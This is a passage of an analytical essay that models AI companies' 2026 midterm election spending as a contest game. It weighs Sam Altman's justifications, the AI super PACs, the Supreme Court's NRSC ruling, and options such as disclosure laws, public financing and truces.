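| A alone abstains | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers support most of what Altman said. A company that abstains alone loses 25, and both companies do better under a cap. It is also consistent to spend 25 while wanting the cap, just as someone can want higher taxes for everyone without voluntarily paying more.

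The model doesn't support matching a rival dollar for dollar, though. If B spends 64, A does best by spending 16, for a net gain of 4. Matching B would give A a net loss of 14. If B spends 100 or more, A should spend nothing.

The waste grows as more companies join. Four equal rivals would each spend 18.75 and net 6.25, but each would net 25 if none of them spent anything. The real contest has more than two players. Meta has its own groups, and Michigan Public reports that Google and Meta both back another super PAC working on California legislative races.

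### Whether the money buys influence

The model assumes that spending buys influence, but the midterms provided little evidence that the AI networks' spending did. In April, *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) found that industry groups had won nearly all the races they had spent on, but their candidates would probably have won most of those anyway.

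By October, journalists had begun to question whether the industry's donations were working. Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, reported that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped. Landymore (2026), in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*, judged that donors were not gaining the political capital they had hoped for. Both articles appeared before the vote in outlets critical of the industry, but Brockman's decision to withhold his second $25 million is consistent with their accounts.

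Money can also influence policy without winning any races. The Brennan Center argued in October 2025 that the industry's spending was already getting results. Its examples were Trump's repeal of Biden's AI rules on his first day in office and a federal plan that July with more than 90 measures, many of which echoed industry lobbyists. The first example is weak, because Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform months before technology companies gave to the inaugural fund. The second is better, but it is more evidence that lobbying and access work than that election advertising does. Adam Kovacevich, the former Google policy executive, suggested to Fortune in June 2026 that technology companies might have little influence on legislation for now. He expected Democrats to take Congress and pass bipartisan AI rules anyway.

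Suppose that only 20 of the 100 depends on money, and that public opinion and party politics split the other 80 evenly. Each company now spends 5, a quarter of the 20, and nets 45. A company that abstains alone still nets 40, so it loses 5 by abstaining instead of 25. That makes Altman's argument for spending much weaker.

Donors can reasonably reply that the stakes are enormous. If the prize is worth 10,000 and money decides only 1% of it, the companies are again competing for 100 and should each spend 25. A law that delayed every new model could cost OpenAI far more than $25 million. To justify abstaining, a company would therefore have to believe that the money does nothing or backfires, not just that it matters little.

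### Abstaining while allies pay

In the model, a company that abstains alone ends up with nothing, but Altman was not alone. Suppose A's side is two people who both benefit fully from whatever law it obtains. If one pays the 25 and the other pays nothing, the second person nets 50. Adding 5 of his own would raise what the side gets to 54.5 but lower his net to 49.5, so even a purely selfish person in his position would keep his money.

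Altman was in roughly this position when he spoke in June. The Brockmans had already given $25 million to Leading the Future, and investors in OpenAI had given more. Tech Policy Press's *Don't Trust Trump, Don't Trust Big Tech* makes a similar point about MAGA Inc., which raised $300 million, part of it from Tools for Humanity and the Brockmans. Altman could decline to donate, and look better for it, while people and companies close to him gave.

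In his defence, Altman doesn't own Brockman's fortune, and many people would object if a chief executive told colleagues which causes they could fund. By not donating, he also gave up the gratitude that politicians would have felt toward him personally. And within about ten days of Altman's remark, Brockman told staff that he too had no plans to give more.

### Who spent first

The networks linked to OpenAI's president and investors acted first. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, according to Fortune (2025). Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Leading the Future and Fairshake shared a spokesman, Josh Vlasto. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Michigan Public that Silicon Valley's political money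 had previously come mainly from executives' own donations and company PACs.

Anthropic announced its first $20 million six months after that launch, as a response to the money on the other side. Altman later made the same argument, but the timeline supported Anthropic's version better. By late June 2026, the groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent more than their opponents. Altman's description of rivals with money was therefore reasonably accurate for that summer, but it omitted that those groups' opponents had started the spending.

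In the model, it doesn't matter who started spending, since A's best choice depends only on what B is spending now. It does matter for blame, because people who start a fight have a weaker claim to self-defence. Altman could reply that he and OpenAI didn't start it, but that works only if "us" in his remark excluded Brockman. Leading the Future's donors take the view that the contest was under way before anyone bought an advertisement, because states were already passing AI laws.

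### One standard for everyone

Altman complained that critics held OpenAI to a different standard from its competitors. But a critic can treat all the companies equally by objecting to all of them, as Sanders more or less did when he opposed the industry's election spending as a whole.

The complaint is stronger against anyone who attacked Leading the Future but praised Public First. They could reply that money spent supporting AI safeguards serves the public, while money spent opposing them serves the donors. That may be right, but it is an argument about AI policy, and a rule on campaign money has to apply equally to people who are wrong about AI.

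Altman's wish for new rules is harder to defend, because he has given up nothing for it. In the model, moving from no limits to a cap of 5 raises each company's net from 25 to 45, so a company that believed the argument should be willing to pay up to 20 for the cap. Endorsing a bill or offering Anthropic a truce would require much less. Yet there is no public sign that Altman has backed any specific measure on campaign money.

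OpenAI sometimes endorses specific laws. In August 2026 it backed a California law that makes AI companies publish safety plans and report any loss of control over a model, according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It also asked the state to add monitoring of models during development.

Perhaps Altman thought that endorsing a campaign-finance bill would be useless given how the courts have ruled, or that a technology billionaire's support would only hurt it. Either would be a sensible reason to keep quiet. But if the rules can't be changed, spending until they change means spending indefinitely, and his hope for reform does not help to defend it.

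### The free-speech case against limits

In the contest model, election spending is pure waste. People who oppose limits disagree, because an advertisement can tell voters something they did not know. A Manhattan voter who learned from the fight over Alex Bores that he had written an AI law was better informed, regardless of who paid. The Supreme Court doesn't require speech to be useful. The FEC quotes the Court's view that free speech has its "fullest and most urgent application" in election campaigns, and that people must be allowed to spend money on their own speech.

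Spending caps can also protect whoever is already ahead. Suppose A is so well known that it starts with the equivalent of 20 in spending. Without a cap, A adds 5, B spends 25, and they split the prize evenly. With a cap of 5, B can spend only 5, so A gets 80 to B's 20 without spending anything.

A member of Congress has this kind of advantage over a challenger, and so does a company whose chief executive can meet the Speaker and both Democratic leaders in one day. Sitting legislators would also write the limits, so they would be tempted to set them low.

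A higher cap would hurt B less, but a cap of 25 in this example would save nobody any money. So a lower cap reduces waste but makes it harder for newcomers to be heard. But unlimited spending did little for newcomers in 2026. The AI networks spent most of their money on incumbents and favourites, apart from the large sums for and against Bores.

### The Supreme Court loosens the rules again

Meanwhile, the law was moving away from what Altman said he wanted. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* to end the limits on what parties can spend in coordination with their candidates. According to Covington, the 2026 limits had ranged from $65,300 to $130,600 for a House candidate and reached $4,071,800 for a Senate candidate in the largest state.

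Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion overruled a 2001 decision that had upheld the limits partly to keep donors from gaining undue influence over officeholders. The Court no longer accepts undue influence as a reason to restrict political money. The majority thought that donation caps, the earmarking rule and disclosure already guarded against donors buying official favours.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that a party could now serve as "the candidate's checking account", as Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to the ABA Journal, she wrote that a donor could give a party as much as half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, but only $7,000 directly to the candidate. The Republicans who brought the case had argued that a party cannot corrupt its own candidates, since the whole point of a party is to influence them. That is a fair point about parties, but Kagan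 was concerned about the donors behind them.

OPB points out that in earlier cases the Court had cited protections of this kind as a reason it could safely remove other limits. In *NRSC*, the Court removed one of these protections and relied on the remaining ones.

The *NRSC* ruling does not directly affect super PACs because, according to the National Law Review, a footnote limits it to parties. But Covington thinks the reasoning weakens the ban on federal contractors' donations to super PACs, and that the caps on donations to parties could be challenged next. If courts struck down the contractor ban, OpenAI would lose what may be its best legal reason for not giving to super PACs, and its policy would clearly be a choice.

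### What would take money out of politics

The surest way to remove private money from elections altogether is a constitutional amendment, which needs approval from two-thirds of both the House and the Senate and then from 38 states. In 2014, 54 senators voted to advance an amendment that would have let Congress and the states limit election spending, 13 fewer than it would have needed to pass. By December 2026, Congress had not sent any such amendment to the states. Democrats had just won control of Congress, but they would hold far fewer than two-thirds of the seats in the Senate.

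Capping donations to super PACs would be easier in principle, because the Supreme Court has never reviewed *SpeechNow*, the appeals court ruling that removed limits on them. The closest real equivalent to the model's cap of 5 was a cap that Maine's voters approved by a large majority. A federal district court had blocked it by October 2025, according to the Brennan Center. After *NRSC*, the Supreme Court looks even less likely to uphold a law like Maine's.

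Disclosure laws have the best chance of surviving in court. They could make some of the money less useful, though they would not directly remove any. In a year when most voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, an advertisement they could trace to AI investors probably helped a candidate less. The best-known bill, the DISCLOSE Act, would make groups that spend on elections, including 501(c)(4) non-profits, name their large donors. Senate Republicans have blocked versions of it since 2010, and it was still not law in late 2026. The new Congress could take it up in January 2027, though President Trump could veto it.

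Public financing made the most progress, all of it at the state and local level. The Brennan Center lists new programmes in three Maryland counties that match small donations with public funds for the 2026 cycle. New York State opened its matching programme to candidates for governor and other statewide offices for the first time. In August 2025, Seattle voters chose by a 19-point margin to keep giving residents vouchers to donate to candidates. No such programme exists for congressional candidates.

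These programmes help candidates who lack rich donors, but they don't stop a super PAC from spending. Arizona once had a scheme that might have discouraged such spending by giving extra public money to candidates whose opponents had more. In the contest model, a government that always topped up the lower spender would guarantee each side 50 whatever it spent. Neither would then spend anything, and each would net 50, the best joint result in the model. Arizona's scheme had a weaker effect because it topped candidates up only to a ceiling. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2011 because, OPB notes, it burdened the right to spend on elections, and that burden was also what would have discouraged private spending.

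Rivals can agree to a truce without a new law. In the 2012 Senate race in Massachusetts, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that whenever an outside group advertised for one of them, that candidate's campaign would pay half the cost of the advertising to a charity chosen by the other. Outside groups mostly stayed off television.

AI companies could have a similar reason to keep a truce, since elections come every two years. In the model, a company that keeps one through three elections nets 150. A company that breaks it in the first election nets 99, then 25 in each of the next two as its rival retaliates, or 149 in total. After a fourth election it would be well behind. The rival can retaliate only if it notices the breach, and a company could hide one by giving to a 501(c)(4), so a truce would work much better with a disclosure law. The truce would also have to include investors such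 as Andreessen and Horowitz, whom no AI company controls.

As of December 2026, there was no publicly known truce on election money between the AI networks. The companies can make joint promises on other matters. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Brockman and other AI executives signed an agreement at the White House in late September to establish voluntary safety standards for the industry.

### The October interview

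Altman returned to the subject in an interview on *Decoded*, a Politico podcast, which other outlets reported on 5 October. He now said that the industry's political spending was clearly not working. This wording paraphrases a Chinese-language summary by 虎嗅网. The harsher phrase "flopped massively" appears in the headline of Charles's article, without quotation marks. Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the same interview for Fortune but didn't mention election money.

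The new view partly undercuts the June argument. If the money isn't working, a company that holds back alone doesn't lose much, and there is little need to fight back, even if the right to do so remains. But Altman was talking about how the public feels about AI. Leading the Future could agree with him about that and still think the prospect of an $8 million attack makes a legislator more careful.

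OpenAI and Anthropic had also moved closer on policy since June. OpenAI had backed the California law, and Altman and other executives had agreed with Dario Amodei's call in September to slow AI development. In the model, companies that want more similar laws have less to gain from winning. If the difference between the two outcomes is worth 40 instead of 100, each spends only 10.

Altman and Amodei still disagreed about how much risk to allow. Amodei had proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, though not catastrophic risks. A company that held Altman's view would still have reason to care who sat in Congress.

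In the accounts of the interview, Altman still does not endorse an amendment, a disclosure bill or a truce, or promise to stay out of super PACs. His doubts about the spending are also practical, which makes them less binding than an objection on principle, because he could decide to donate if someone found advertisements that worked.

On election night, as Democrats were winning Congress, Altman posted that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this principle should limit AI progress. The passages Tangermann quotes from the post do not mention campaign money.
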